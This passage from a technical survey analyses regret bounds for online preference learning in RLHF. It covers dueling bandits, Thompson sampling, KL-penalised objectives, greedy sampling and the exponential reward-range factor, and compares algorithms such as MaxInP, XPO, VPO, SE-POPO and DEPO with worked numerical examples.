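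The simulations are less conclusive about regret. Bengs and colleagues found that CoLSTIM had the lowest regret and that MaxInP was only slightly better than choosing pairs at random. CoLSTIM still beat MaxInP when CoLSTIM was set up for the wrong noise distribution and MaxInP for the right one. But Saha and Gopalan, who also used 50 candidates and ten features, found MaxInP clearly better than three older algorithms. Bengs and colleagues had to choose MaxInP's settings themselves because the original experiments don't report them, so tuning may explain part of the difference.

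Thompson sampling replaces the explicit bonus with randomness. The learner keeps a posterior distribution over θ, meaning a weight for each possible θ given the labels so far. It draws two values of θ independently and shows the best response under each. The two responses often differ while θ is still uncertain, which gives the learner an informative comparison, and they usually match once the labels leave little doubt about θ.

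Plain Thompson sampling can explore too little. *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Zhang, describes a case in which it is suboptimal because it doesn't favour optimistic models strongly enough. Zhang adds a term that gives more weight to models whose best available reward is high. Li, Zhao and Gu adapt this term to pairs by subtracting the reward of the opposing response, since labels depend only on differences in reward. Their algorithm, FGTS.CDB, has expected regret of order d√T, with κ treated as a constant. It doesn't have to list the plausible winners or compare all pairs, so it also works when the set of responses is infinite. The difficult step is sampling from the posterior, which the learner has to do approximately, for example by taking noisy gradient steps. Li, Zhao and Gu report much lower regret than MaxInP and CoLSTIM,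 but only on synthetic data.

All of these methods need some description of uncertainty. Saha and Krishnamurthy, in *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability* (2021), instead use a regression routine that predicts the outcome of a comparison and updates after every label. Their guarantee requires the routine to keep its squared error low over the whole run and the true preference probabilities to belong to the class of functions it can represent. A developer can use any regression method that meets these requirements. In 2015, Dudík and colleagues had presented one algorithm that had optimal regret but was computationally intractable and another that was practical but had worse regret. Saha and Krishnamurthy's method is computationally efficient and has optimal regret under their assumptions.

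Without features, the choice can be simpler. *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gaillard, 2022) runs two ordinary bandit learners side by side. Each picks one response and records a loss when the other's response wins. The expected regret of the pair equals the average of the two learners' regrets, so guarantees for ordinary bandits carry over. With K responses, this gives regret of order √(KT) even if preferences change adversarially. If preferences stay fixed and one response beats each of the others with probability at least 1/2 + Δ, the regret is of order K · log(T)/Δ. Logarithmic regret is possible here because a fixed margin eventually becomes detectable, unlike the shrinking margin in the lower bound. A KL penalty can also produce logarithmic regret, by a different mechanism. Both bounds grow with K because comparing two responses teaches these learners nothing about a third. This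 rules the method out for free-form text.

### Surprises with non-linear rewards

For linear rewards, the number of features limits how often the learner's predictions about a new comparison can be far off. The eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013, extends this limit to other classes of reward functions.

For a small accuracy ε, a new pair can still surprise the learner if some reward function in the class matches the true reward gaps on all earlier pairs to within a total squared error of ε², but misses the new pair's gap by more than ε. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of pairs in which each one could be a surprise. If responses A, B and C have unrelated rewards, A–B and B–C can each be a surprise, but A–C cannot once both have been answered accurately. For linear rewards, the dimension is about d · log(1/ε).

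In general, the regret of an optimistic learner is of order

√(T · eluder dimension · log N),

leaving out κ, where N is roughly the number of reward functions that the learner would have to tell apart. For linear rewards both log N and the eluder dimension are about d, up to logarithms, and the formula returns d√T. Ben Yahmed and colleagues, who define a version suited to preference labels, point out that only the analysis uses this quantity. The algorithm can run without anyone computing it.

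The formula is only useful if the reward class has some structure. Suppose one response has a reward of 1, all the others have a reward of 0, and the exception could be any of them. However many other responses have been compared, the next untested one could still be the exception. The eluder dimension is then about as large as the number of responses, and no choice of pairs avoids a search through them. Such bounds apply to language models only to the extent that similar responses have similar rewards.

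### One label for a whole conversation

A single answer can count as one arm, however many tokens it contains. In a conversation, the user's next message depends on the previous answer, so the theory treats the conversation as a sequence of H steps. At each step the learner sees a state (the conversation so far), takes an action (the next answer) and moves to a new state. The full sequence of states and actions is a trajectory. In each round the learner runs two policies, and a person says which trajectory was better. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that the person prefers one trajectory depends on the difference between the two trajectories' rewards, each summed over all H steps.

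The single label makes learning harder in two ways. It doesn't show which step decided the preference, so the learner has to infer this by combining many comparisons. Total rewards can also differ much more than single-step rewards. If each step's reward is between 0 and 1, two totals can differ by as much as H, and κ grows exponentially with H. It is about 150 for H = 5 and about 22,000 for H = 10.

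In the linear case, the features of a trajectory are the sum of the features of its steps. If the learner also knows how each action changes the state, it can calculate the average features of any policy and choose between policies much as it would between responses. Saha, Pacchiano and Lee study this kind of problem in *Dueling RL* (2021). In *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026) say that the *Dueling RL* algorithm has sublinear regret under known transitions, but that it has to optimise over a large class of policies and it is unclear how anyone would implement it. They credit Wu and Sun (2023) with the first efficient method for linear problems, which explores by adding random noise to its estimates instead of searching through policies.

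Feng and Fu (2025), in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, drop the linearity assumption. Their learner samples a value function, which estimates the total future reward of each action. They prove a regret bound of order √T, multiplied by factors for the number of steps, the size of the function class and its Bellman eluder dimension. A value function is consistent if the value now equals the immediate reward plus the best value at the next step. The Bellman eluder dimension counts surprises in how far a value function departs from this consistency. The analysis suggests drawing one trajectory from the newest policy and the other from an older one.

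The assumptions are strong. The function class has to contain the true value function and stay closed under the consistency equation. The main analysis assumes known transitions, although Feng and Fu argue that estimating them adds nothing to the leading term. The regret is Bayesian, meaning it is averaged over problems drawn from a known prior, so it could be higher for a particular set of users. The bound also depends on a power of κ. Feng and Fu give κ as 2 for the sigmoid, but by their own definition κ is at least 4, because the sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4. Over gaps of up to H, κ grows like e^H.

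Pavlovic and colleagues don't assume known transitions. They require the rewards and transitions to be smooth in the sense of a kernel, a function that measures how similar two state–action pairs are. Smoothness enters through a number b > 1 that describes how quickly the kernel's finer components fade. Their algorithm runs in polynomial time and has regret of order

T^(1 − (b−1)²/(2b(b+1))).

The exponent is always below 1 and approaches 1/2 for very smooth functions. For the widely used Matérn kernels, b = 1 + 2ν/d, where ν is the smoothness and d the number of dimensions. With ν = 2.5 and d = 5, b is 2 and regret grows like T^(11/12). Halving the average regret then takes 4,096 times as many rounds, compared with four times as many at a √T rate. The result is important because it shows that one label per pair of trajectories is enough to reach the optimal policy eventually, but the slow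 rate would make collecting enough labels expensive.

### Reading the bounds

The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, except where a logarithm is the main term. Dueling-bandit papers often treat κ as a constant, but the table includes it for linear rewards.

| Setting | Algorithm | Regret after T rounds | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| K responses, no features | Two bandit learners (Saha and Gaillard) | √(KT), or K · log(T)/Δ with fixed preferences | The second rate needs one response that beats all others by a margin Δ |
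| Linear rewards | MaxInP (Saha and Gopalan) | κ·d·√T | Bradley–Terry labels; candidate sets drawn independently from one distribution |
| Linear rewards, K candidates | Sta'D (Saha and Gopalan) | κ√(dT · log K) | As for MaxInP |
| Linear rewards | CoLSTIM (Bengs and colleagues) | κ·d·√T | Known link between gaps and win probabilities; features span all dimensions |
| Linear rewards | FGTS.CDB (Li, Zhao and Gu) | κ·d·√T on average | Bradley–Terry labels; a smooth prior |
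| Trajectories, linear rewards | *Dueling RL* | Sublinear | Known transitions; search over policies |
| Trajectories, general value functions | Thompson sampling (Feng and Fu) | √T times problem-dependent factors | Known prior; closed function class; known transitions in the main analysis |
| Trajectories, kernels | PROSTO (Pavlovic and colleagues) | T^(1 − (b−1)²/(2b(b+1))) | Smooth rewards and transitions |

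Suppose d = 10, T is one million and rewards lie between −1 and 1. The largest possible gap is 2, so κ is about 9.5 and κ·d·√T is about 95,000. That is less than 0.1 per round, compared with a worst possible loss of 2, so the guarantee looks useful.

But this calculation ignores the constants, the logarithms and the start-up phase. Saha and Gopalan's theorem for MaxInP gives most of these terms. Their proof uses the sigmoid's slope both at the true gaps and at the gaps predicted by nearby estimates. The predicted gaps can reach 4, which raises κ to about 57. With a permitted failure probability of 2%, and still without the start-up phase, the bound is about 7 million. A learner that made the worst possible choice in all one million rounds would lose only 2 million. The bound doesn't fall below the worst possible loss until T reaches roughly 19 million.

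In simulations, the same algorithms show clear differences in regret within 2,000 rounds, so the bound greatly overstates regret. It is more informative about how regret grows. Quadrupling the number of rounds should about double the total regret and halve the average per round, and doubling the number of features should about double both. Much of the overestimate comes from κ, which appears in newer algorithms' bounds only in a term that doesn't grow with √T.

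## Adding a penalty for leaving the reference model

The bounds in the previous section compare the learner with the best response to each prompt. But developers usually train with a KL penalty, which makes the penalised optimum π_opt the benchmark. Under the penalised objective J, regret can grow with log T instead of √T.

### Why small errors cost so little

The two responses in the lower bound for unpenalised regret have rewards that differ by 0.01. A learner that can't tell them apart and shows each half the time has a regret of 50 after 10,000 rounds. If we add a penalty with η = 1 and a uniform reference policy, the optimal policy gives the better response a probability of only 50.25%, so an even split is close to optimal. The learner's regret is then 0.0000125 per round, or 0.125 in total.

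Without a penalty, the best policy jumps from one response to the other when the ranking of their rewards changes, so an error of 0.01 in the estimated gap can reduce the reward by 0.01 in every round. With a penalty, the probabilities shift gradually as the estimates change. J is also flat near its maximum, so a slightly wrong policy loses an amount proportional to the square of the error. In the running example with η = 1, underestimating A's reward by 0.1 lowers J by 0.0011 per round, and underestimating it by 0.2 lowers J by 0.0046, about four times as much.

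### The derivation

The proof bounds the loss in each round by a squared error, expresses that error in terms of the policy the learner uses, and sums the bounds over all rounds.

For a given prompt, let g(y) be the estimated reward of response y minus its true reward. Consider the rewards r + s·g, which move from the truth at s = 0 to the estimate at s = 1. Let π_s be the best penalised policy for these rewards and L(s) its loss, which equals (1/η) · KL(π_s ‖ π_opt). As s increases, the closed-form solution implies that π_s(y) changes at the rate η · π_s(y) · (g(y) − the mean of g under π_s). Differentiating L and substituting this rate gives

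L′(s) = η · s · Var_s(g),

where Var_s(g) is the variance of the error over responses drawn from π_s. Both L and its slope are zero at s = 0. Integrating up to s = 1 gives

loss = η · ∫₀¹ s · Var_s(g) ds ≤ (η/2) · (the largest Var_s(g) for s between 0 and 1).

The variance stays the same if every estimate is too high by the same amount. This suits preference feedback, which can't reveal the absolute level of the rewards.

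The learner may never have used the intermediate policy π_s, so its data may provide little information about the error under that policy. Zhao and colleagues' algorithm, KL-UCB, solves this with optimism by adding a bonus b to each estimated reward, large enough that the total is at least the true reward with high probability. The error g is then never negative. Raising s moves probability towards responses with a larger g, so the average of g² is highest at s = 1, under the learner's own policy. The optimistic estimate exceeds the true reward by at most 2b, so the loss in round t is at most a constant times η · E[b²], where the expectation is over the learner's own responses.

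The bonus is proportional to the uncertainty w_t of the chosen response. The unpenalised proof had to bound the sum of the w_t, which gave √T. With the penalty, the sum of squares is all that is needed. If w_t falls like √(d/t), the sum of the w_t is about 2√(dT), while the sum of their squares is about d · log T. Including the width of the confidence region, the result is

R(T) ≲ η · d · log T · log N,

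where N is the number of candidate reward functions. For general reward classes, the eluder dimension takes the place of d · log T. The average loss per round now falls roughly as 1/T, so reducing it tenfold takes about ten times as many rounds instead of a hundred.

Zhao and colleagues prove a similar bound for conversations of H steps by replacing the optimal policy with the learned one, one step at a time. Each replacement is a one-step problem, and combining them adds a factor of H². Both proofs assume the learner sees numerical rewards. Zhao and colleagues say the results extend readily to comparisons but don't carry out the extension.

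### The term that earlier proofs gave away

Xiong and colleagues had already analysed the penalised objective in 2023, with preference feedback, and obtained a √T bound. Their algorithm uses two policies. The main policy is the best one under the current reward estimate. The other, which they call the enhancer, produces the second response and is chosen to be as informative as possible relative to the main policy. It must also stay close enough to the main policy that it could still be optimal. For linear rewards, and ignoring logarithms, the average regret of the two policies is at most of order

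κ·d·√T − (1/η) · [KL(π_opt ‖ π₁) + … + KL(π_opt ‖ π_T)],

where π_t is the main policy in round t.

The subtracted term is the benefit of the penalty. Its size is unknown in advance, and it is close to zero once the main policy is close to optimal, so the guarantee is still √T.

An exact formula for the loss in one round shows what this analysis misses:

loss = (mean of g under π_t − mean of g under π_opt) − (1/η) · KL(π_opt ‖ π_t).

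When the learner underestimates A's reward by 0.1 at η = 1, the bracket is 0.0023 and the subtracted term is 0.0011. The bracket is small because the two policies are nearly the same, so the error has almost the same mean under both. A standard optimistic proof bounds the two means separately, which leaves a term as large as the error. Zhao and colleagues point out that such proofs then also discard the KL term, and end up with a sum of bonuses where a sum of squared bonuses would be enough.

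Xiong and colleagues' analysis is still useful for developers who collect labels in large batches. If each round has m comparisons and there are at least about d · log T rounds, one of the interim policies falls short of the optimum by at most about κ√(d/m). After that, more accuracy requires larger batches rather than more updates. In practice, Xiong and colleagues replace the enhancer with variants of the main policy and train with iterative DPO. They report that a seven-billion-parameter model trained this way has a win rate of 34.79% on AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with those of a fixed opponent. This result supports the practical method but doesn't test whether the error shrinks with batch size at the predicted rate.

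### Dropping the exploration bonus

Computing a bonus for every possible response is expensive, and for large models usually infeasible. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, proved that a learner can do without it. In each round their algorithm

1. fits a reward function to all past labels by maximum likelihood;
2. draws one response from the best penalised policy for that estimate;
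3. draws the other response from the reference policy;
4. collects the label.

This works because the penalty already forces some exploration. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best penalised policy for any reward function gives each response between e^(−η) and e^η times its reference probability. At η = 1, even a response the learner wrongly considers worthless keeps more than a third of its reference probability, whereas an unpenalised greedy learner could drop it altogether.

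Under Bradley–Terry, the regret of greedy sampling is logarithmic in T, but the bound has a factor exponential in η. Wu and colleagues' theorem gives this factor as e^η. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, trace the constants through the proof and find that it is η · e^(2η). With a penalty coefficient of 0.1, η is 10 and e^(2η) is about 485 million.

Part of this exponential dependence reflects how greedy learners can actually behave. A greedy learner, like online DPO, can't discover a good response until it happens to sample it. If the reference policy almost never produces that response, the wait under a weak penalty can be exponential in η. An optimistic learner treats the untested response as good until the data show otherwise, so it tries the response almost immediately.

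The guarantee also counts only the first response towards regret and ignores the second, which is drawn from the reference policy. In the running example at η = 1, the reference policy loses 0.31 per round. If users read both responses and regret is the average over the two, the reference draws alone add about 1,500 over 10,000 rounds, and total regret grows in proportion to T. The logarithmic bound therefore suits paid annotation better than a product that shows users both answers.

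### Greedy sampling without the eluder dimension

Wu and colleagues' bound still includes the eluder dimension, which can be enormous for rich reward classes. In September 2026, Wang and colleagues removed it for the same algorithm. Their bound under Bradley–Terry is of order

η · e^(2η) · log T · log(N·T/δ),

where δ is the permitted probability of failure.

The proof is simplest with numerical rewards, and it compares policies directly instead of counting surprises. If two policies are each optimal for some reward function, the probabilities they assign to any response differ by a factor of at most e^(2η). Data from any earlier round can therefore be used to bound the squared error under the intermediate policy π_s, up to that factor. After t − 1 rounds, the squared error averaged over the earlier policies is at most a constant times log(N·T/δ)/(t − 1). The loss in round t is at most η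 · e^(2η) times this bound, and the sum of 1/(t − 1) over the rounds is about log T.

The improvement is clearest in the earlier example of a single response with a reward of 1 hidden among others with a reward of 0. With 1,000 responses, the eluder dimension is about 1,000, but log N is only about 7. The penalty makes finding the exception matter less, though it doesn't help the learner find it any faster. With a uniform reference policy and η = 1, the optimal policy produces the exception only 0.27% of the time, and a learner that never finds it loses 0.0007 per round, or about 7 over 10,000 rounds. At η = 20, that learner loses about 0.65 per round.

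The constants are again large. With numerical rewards, Wang and colleagues' explicit bound is η + 72η · e^(2η) · (1 + log T) · log(2N·T³/δ). For η = 1, T = 10,000, N = about 22,000 candidate reward functions and δ = 2%, it is about 229,000. The loss in this setting can't exceed 0.5 per round, or 5,000 over these 10,000 rounds, so the bound is uninformative until T is close to a million.

In two simulation studies, neither using a language model, a bonus lowered regret in some settings and raised it in others. Wu and colleagues used linear rewards, six responses and η = 1, and found that greedy sampling had slightly higher regret than optimism under the Bradley–Terry model. Wang and colleagues used numerical rewards and three responses for each of three prompts, and ran 5,000 rounds at values of η from 0.5 to 2,000. Greedy sampling had substantially lower regret at small and moderate η, but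 optimism overtook it as η grew and the penalty weakened. Differences in feedback and bonus size may explain why the two studies' results differ at small η.

### How far the logarithm can be improved

For a fixed list of K options with numerical rewards, the best achievable regret is almost fully known. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version of KL-UCB and finds two regimes. In the regime where η is at most √(T/K), regret is at most of order ηK · log²T, and no algorithm can guarantee less than order ηK · log(T/(η²K)). For fixed η and K, these bounds differ by a factor of log T. Ji and colleagues suspect that the gap comes from requiring the upper bound to hold with high probability instead of on average. The general bound of Zhao and colleagues would give ηK² · log²T here, which is larger than the new upper bound by a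 factor of K.

The lower bound needs a different construction from the unpenalised case. The usual construction hides one good option among K. Under a strong penalty and a uniform reference policy, even the optimal policy chooses that option only about 1/K of the time, so missing it adds too little regret to give the right bound. Ji and colleagues instead let half the options have rewards slightly above or below 1/2. After t rounds, the learner has seen each option about t/K times and can't reliably detect differences of size √(K/t). A mistake on one option adds regret of about η/K times the square of that difference, which is η/t. With mistakes on a fixed share of the K options, the regret in round t is about ηK/t, and summing over rounds gives the logarithm in the bound. The hardest difference to detect changes with t, so the final proof spreads the rewards over a continuous range to make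 a single set of problems hard in every round.

Once η exceeds √(T/K), the penalty is too weak to help, and regret is of order √(KT), up to logarithms, however large η becomes. Ji and colleagues ran a simulation with four options over a million rounds. On logarithmic axes, the worst-case regret without a penalty rose with a slope of 1/2, consistent with √T growth. With a penalty, the slope declined over time, and more so for smaller η.

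Wang and colleagues prove upper bounds with the same two regimes for an optimistic algorithm under the Bradley–Terry model. Up to logarithmic factors, regret is at most the smaller of η·d and √(dT), where d is now the eluder dimension. Their bound for greedy sampling has no such cap and grows exponentially as the penalty weakens.

### Which bound is better at a given penalty

Suppose d = 10 and T = 10,000, so log T is about 9.2. The table ignores constants and the factors involving N.

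| η | Greedy sampling: η·e^(2η)·log T | Optimism: η·d·log T | Optimism: √(dT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13 | 46 | 316 |
| 1 | 68 | 92 | 316 |
| 2 | 1,006 | 184 | 316 |
| 5 | about 1 million | 461 | 316 |

The logarithmic bound for optimism is 92η, which reaches √(dT) ≈ 316 at η ≈ 3.4. For larger η, √(dT) is the better guarantee. The greedy bound is smaller than 92η only when e^(2η) is below d, or η is below about 1.15.

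These crossing points are rough and leave out the bounds' dependence on N, which is log N in the logarithmic bound and √(log N) in the square-root bound. With linear rewards, log N is about d, and including it lowers the crossing from 3.4 to about 1.1. Longer runs raise the crossing, to about 23 for T = one million if the N terms are still left out. For any fixed η, the logarithmic bound eventually becomes the smaller one, but a developer with a weak penalty and a limited budget for labels may never reach that point.

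### Penalties other than KL

The squared error in the derivation comes from the curvature of the penalty, so other curved penalties should also give fast rates. According to Wang and colleagues, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove polylogarithmic regret for greedy sampling with strongly convex penalties, whose curvature never falls below a fixed positive level. The result assumes a bilinear model of preferences and data that cover the features. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) study f-divergences, a family of penalties, including KL, that average a convex function of the ratio π/π_ref.

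But curvature alone doesn't guarantee exploration. Suppose the penalty is 1/(2η) times the squared distance between the policy's probabilities and the reference policy's. In the running example, the optimal policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 1/3 + η, 1/3 and 1/3 − η, so C's probability reaches zero at η = 1/3. A greedy learner that drew both responses from its own policy could likewise give a good response zero probability after a few misleading labels, and would then get no more data on it. The KL penalty prevents this because its optimal policies never give zero probability to a response that the reference policy can produce.

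### What low penalised regret is worth

Logarithmic regret means that the learner quickly approaches π_opt. Whether that helps users depends on how good π_opt is. The table compares always using the uniform reference policy with using π_opt from the start, over 10,000 rounds of the running example.

| η | Penalised regret of the reference policy | Average reward of π_opt | Reward π_opt loses compared with always showing A |
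|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 333 | 1.07 | 9,330 |
| 1 | 3,090 | 1.58 | 4,250 |
| 5 | 7,820 | 1.99 | 68 |

At η = 0.1, a learner that ignores every label has a penalised regret of only 333, because the target barely differs from the learner's starting point. Ji and colleagues also caution that an algorithm with logarithmic penalised regret may not have optimal ordinary regret.

Weakening the penalty doesn't turn the logarithmic rate into a faster way to find the best response. If the reference policy produces the best response with probability p, the ordinary regret of the interim policies is at most

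penalised regret + T · log(1/p)/η.

The second term falls as η grows, but the logarithmic bound on the first term rises in proportion to η. The total is smallest when η is about √(T/d), up to logarithms, and is then of order √(dT) again. This matches the lower bound for unpenalised regret, which holds for any choice of penalty.

A developer may still prefer J, for example to keep answers varied. But these theorems don't capture the penalty's usual purpose, which is to limit the damage from errors in the reward model. They assume the true reward is among the candidates and use it to measure regret, so the penalty counts against any departure from the reference policy, even one that gives users better answers.

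## Avoiding comparisons that teach little

The bounds for linear rewards multiply √T by κ, and the analysis of greedy sampling keeps κ small by assuming that rewards lie between 0 and 1. With a wider range of rewards, κ can be large enough to make a guarantee meaningless. The factor reflects the fact that when one response is far better than the other, almost everyone prefers it, so the label gives very little information about the size of the gap.

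### Why an almost certain label says little

The Bradley–Terry curve σ is steepest when the reward gap between two responses is zero and flattens as the gap grows, which researchers call saturation. If the gap rises from 0 to 1, the better response's win rate rises from 50% to 73%, which a developer can detect with a modest number of labels. An increase from 5 to 6 raises the win rate only from 99.3% to 99.8%.

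The slope of the curve, σ′, determines how many labels the developer needs. After n comparisons of one pair, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 1/√(n · σ′(gap)).

| True gap | Win rate of the better response | 1/σ′ | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4 | 400 |
| 2 | 88% | 9.5 | 950 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 | 15,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 | 2.2 million |

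Rewards between −5 and 5 allow gaps of up to 10 between two responses, so κ for this range is 2 + e^10 + e^(−10), or about 22,000. At a gap of 10, the worse response wins about once in 22,000 comparisons. It has a 64% chance of never winning in 10,000 comparisons, and if it never wins, the best-fitting gap is the largest one the model allows. If raters flip 1% of their labels at random, the fitted gap settles at no more than ln 99, or about 4.6, however large the true gap is.

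Saturation also hides differences between good responses if the learner compares them only with a bad one. A developer may care more about these differences than about exactly how bad the bad response is. Suppose two good responses have rewards of 5 and 4, and a bad one has a reward of −5. The good responses beat the bad one 99.995% and 99.988% of the time. Estimating the difference between the two good responses' rewards with a standard error of 0.5 takes about 120,000 comparisons of each with the bad one, but only about 20 comparisons of the good responses with each other.

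### Where κ enters the regret bounds

Chen and colleagues trace the exponential factor to one step in the standard proofs. An optimistic analysis bounds regret by the error in the estimated rewards, but the labels only limit the error in the predicted win probabilities. To get from one to the other, the proof divides by the slope:

error in the reward gap ≈ error in the win probability / σ′(gap).

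Without an assumption about which reward gaps will occur, a proof has to use the flattest slope, which multiplies the whole bound by κ. For rewards between −5 and 5, this makes the bound about 5,500 times larger than if every comparison were between equally good responses, where 1/σ′ is 4.

This suggests that a learner could largely avoid this factor by showing pairs of similar quality. Chen and colleagues argue that the factor is a limitation of existing algorithms as well as of their proofs, because many of these algorithms draw one response from the reference policy. Once the interim policy is much better than the reference policy, it wins almost every comparison and the labels no longer help improve it. On questions with a single correct answer, for example, raters prefer the right answer nearly every time.

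### Bonuses in the training objective

Two algorithms from 2024 made optimism practical for language models: exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), by Xie and colleagues, and value-incentivised preference optimisation (VPO), by Cen and colleagues. Neither computes an uncertainty for each possible response. Both instead choose the reward function r that maximises

log-likelihood of the labels + α · [J*(r) − the average of r under a calibration policy].

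J*(r) is the highest achievable value of the penalised objective if r is correct, so the bonus favours reward functions under which good results are possible. The constant α sets the strength of the bonus. Subtracting the average reward under a fixed calibration policy stops the learner from raising the bonus by adding the same amount to every reward.

The closed-form solution turns the bonus into a short addition to DPO. If π_r is the optimal policy for r, then r equals (1/η) · log(π_r/π_ref) + (1/η) · log Z, and J*(r) equals (1/η) · log Z. The bracket is therefore

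−(1/η) · (the average of log(π_r/π_ref) under the calibration policy).

Maximising this term shifts probability away from responses that the calibration policy tends to produce and towards others, including ones the learner has rarely tried. XPO uses the reference policy as the calibration policy.

The guaranteed bounds for these methods still grow exponentially with the reward range. Xie and colleagues asked whether any sample-efficient online algorithm could remain effective when that range is large. Chen and colleagues report that Xie and colleagues suspected the exponential dependence might be unavoidable.

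### Raising the opponent in stages

Chen and colleagues answered with SE-POPO (2025), which makes two changes. Its bonus is the predicted probability that the policy beats an opponent, called the sampler, so optimism applies to win probabilities instead of rewards. It also replaces the sampler at intervals, starting with the reference policy and then using the policy trained in the previous interval.

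Within an interval, the algorithm controls preference regret, the loss in win probability against the current sampler. Controlling this regret limits the loss in reward only if the sampler is reasonably good. Chen and colleagues prove that when a response is at most 1 unit better than the sampler's, its shortfall in reward is at most 20R times its shortfall in win probability, where R is the full reward range.

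A poor sampler can still help find a better one. Suppose the best response has a reward of 5, the sampler has a reward of −5, and an interval brings the policy's win rate against the sampler within five percentage points of the best possible. The policy then wins at least 95% of comparisons, so its reward must be at least 2.9 above the sampler's. If each new policy becomes the next sampler, the sampler's reward rises from −5 to at least −2.1, then 0.9, then 3.5. The learner never has to distinguish a 99.99% win rate from a 99.995% one. In general, about R intervals are enough.

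With d features and N candidate reward functions, SE-POPO finds a policy within ε of the best after a number of comparisons of order

d · R⁷ · log N / ε².

The theorem assumes that win probabilities are linear in known features, but Chen and colleagues extend it to more general classes. The KL penalty must become negligible as the run gets longer.

At moderate ranges, the R⁷ factor in SE-POPO's sample size can be larger than the corresponding factor in the older form. Leaving other factors aside, a regret bound of κ·d·√T implies a sample size proportional to κ². For R = 5, κ² is about 23,000 and R⁷ is about 78,000, so the older form is better. For R = 10, κ² is about 485 million and R⁷ is 10 million, so SE-POPO has the better guarantee.

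Chen and colleagues compared SE-POPO with iterative DPO and XPO on the same Llama 3 model as in their test of weak opponents, again with simulated labels. Each method trained the model on UltraFeedback prompts for three iterations, and the table gives the results after the third. MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2 are both public tests of answer quality, and the AlpacaEval 2 score here adjusts for answer length.

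| Method | Win rate on held-out prompts | Average reward on held-out prompts | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 72.4% | −2.33 | 36.1% | 8.28 |
| XPO | 73.0% | −2.09 | 38.2% | 8.21 |
| SE-POPO | 73.3% | −2.03 | 40.1% | 8.39 |

SE-POPO had the best score in every column, but its lead over XPO on held-out prompts was only 0.3 percentage points, and Chen and colleagues give no error bars for these scores. The differences are larger on the public benchmarks, but these use a different judge from the one in training, and Chen and colleagues say that such results offer little insight into practical performance. The models trained with XPO and SE-POPO also wrote answers about 4% longer than the DPO model's. The comparison used the same reward range for all three methods, so it doesn't show whether SE-POPO's advantage grows with the range, as the theory predicts.

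The full bonus requires the model to generate new responses during each update, which was too slow for the experiments. So Chen and colleagues kept only a term that lowers the probability of the sampler's responses, and proved that the resulting error shrinks as the penalty shrinks.

### When optimism repeats the wrong comparison

Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, proved that the exponential dependence of some earlier algorithms does occur. In VPO, both responses in a comparison come from the current policy, but the bonus depends on how responses compare with the calibration policy, so the comparisons VPO collects can differ from the ones its bonus favors.

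One example has three responses and a uniform reference policy. The best response has a reward of 1 and the others have a reward of 0, but the learner only knows that rewards lie between 0 and some limit r_max. The calibration policy happens to put more than half its probability on the best response. With probability 4/9, the first comparison doesn't include the best response, and the following steps keep it out.

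1. The label compares the two poor responses and gives no information about the best one.
2. The bonus favours reward functions that make the calibration policy look bad, so the learner sets the best response's reward to 0 and at least one poor response's reward to r_max.
3. The new policy produces the best response with probability at most 1/(2 + e^(η·r_max)).
4. The next comparison is therefore almost certain to involve only the poor responses again.

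If η·r_max is at least 3, then with probability at least 0.16, every policy from round 2 to round ½ · e^(η·r_max) falls short of the optimum by at least 1/2. This period lasts about 11,000 rounds when η·r_max is 10 and about 240 million when it is 20, and regret grows linearly throughout.

Drawing one response from the calibration policy would fix this mismatch, and Li and Yan interpret XPO as doing so with the reference policy. But if the reference policy is poor, comparisons with its responses can saturate, which causes a different failure. Suppose it almost always produces a response with a reward of 0, while two rare responses have rewards of r_max and r_max − 2. Both rare responses beat the usual one almost every time, so the learner gives them the same estimate and produces them equally often. The optimal policy would favour the better one by at least e² to 1 when η is at least 1.

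Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 1/64, the loss in this example is at least 0.01 in every round from the second up to the smaller of M and ½ · e^(r_max), where 1/M is the reference probability of each rare response. With r_max = 10 and M = 20,000, the bound holds for about 11,000 rounds. The probability and the loss are small, and both examples are deliberately unfavourable. The examples show that no general guarantee without the exponential factor is possible for these sampling rules, but they don't show how a typical run will behave.

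Li and Yan's alternative compares a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy. The calibration policy also moves, so the bonus and the comparisons concern the same recent policies. For a fixed list of responses without prompts, they prove that penalised regret grows no faster than

T^((1 + η)/(1 + 2η)),

multiplied by factors that are polynomial in the number of responses and the reward range. The bound also has a factor of M^(1/η), where M now measures how strongly the reference policy can favour a much worse response over a better one. This factor is only about 2 for M = 1,000 and η = 10.

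The exponent is 0.52 at η = 10, 0.67 at η = 1 and 0.92 at η = 0.1, so a stronger penalty (smaller η) makes the guarantee worse. A stronger penalty improved the bounds in the previous section, which had a better rate in T but, for greedy sampling, a constant that grows exponentially with η. Li and Yan conjecture that removing all exponential dependence requires a worse rate in T, but they have not proved it.

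### Exploration based on past comparisons

Zhang and colleagues criticise the same bonuses for a different reason. The bonuses average over responses from particular policies, and a small set of past labels may give a poor estimate of that average. If a few labels make a kind of response look bad, the policy stops producing it and may never gather the data that would correct the mistake.

Their method from May 2026, data-dependent exploration for preference optimization (DEPO), keeps a record of which kinds of comparison the learner has already made. It represents each response by averaging the last-layer activations of a frozen language model and projecting them to a smaller number of features. For a pair with feature difference z, the bonus in the predicted win probability is

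σ(estimated reward gap + c_t · √(zᵀV⁻¹z)),

where V adds up zzᵀ over past comparisons. The square root is the same measure of uncertainty that MaxInP uses for linear rewards. DEPO adds it to the DPO objective, so the learner doesn't have to search through all possible pairs. After each comparison, an inexpensive formula updates V⁻¹ without inverting the matrix again.

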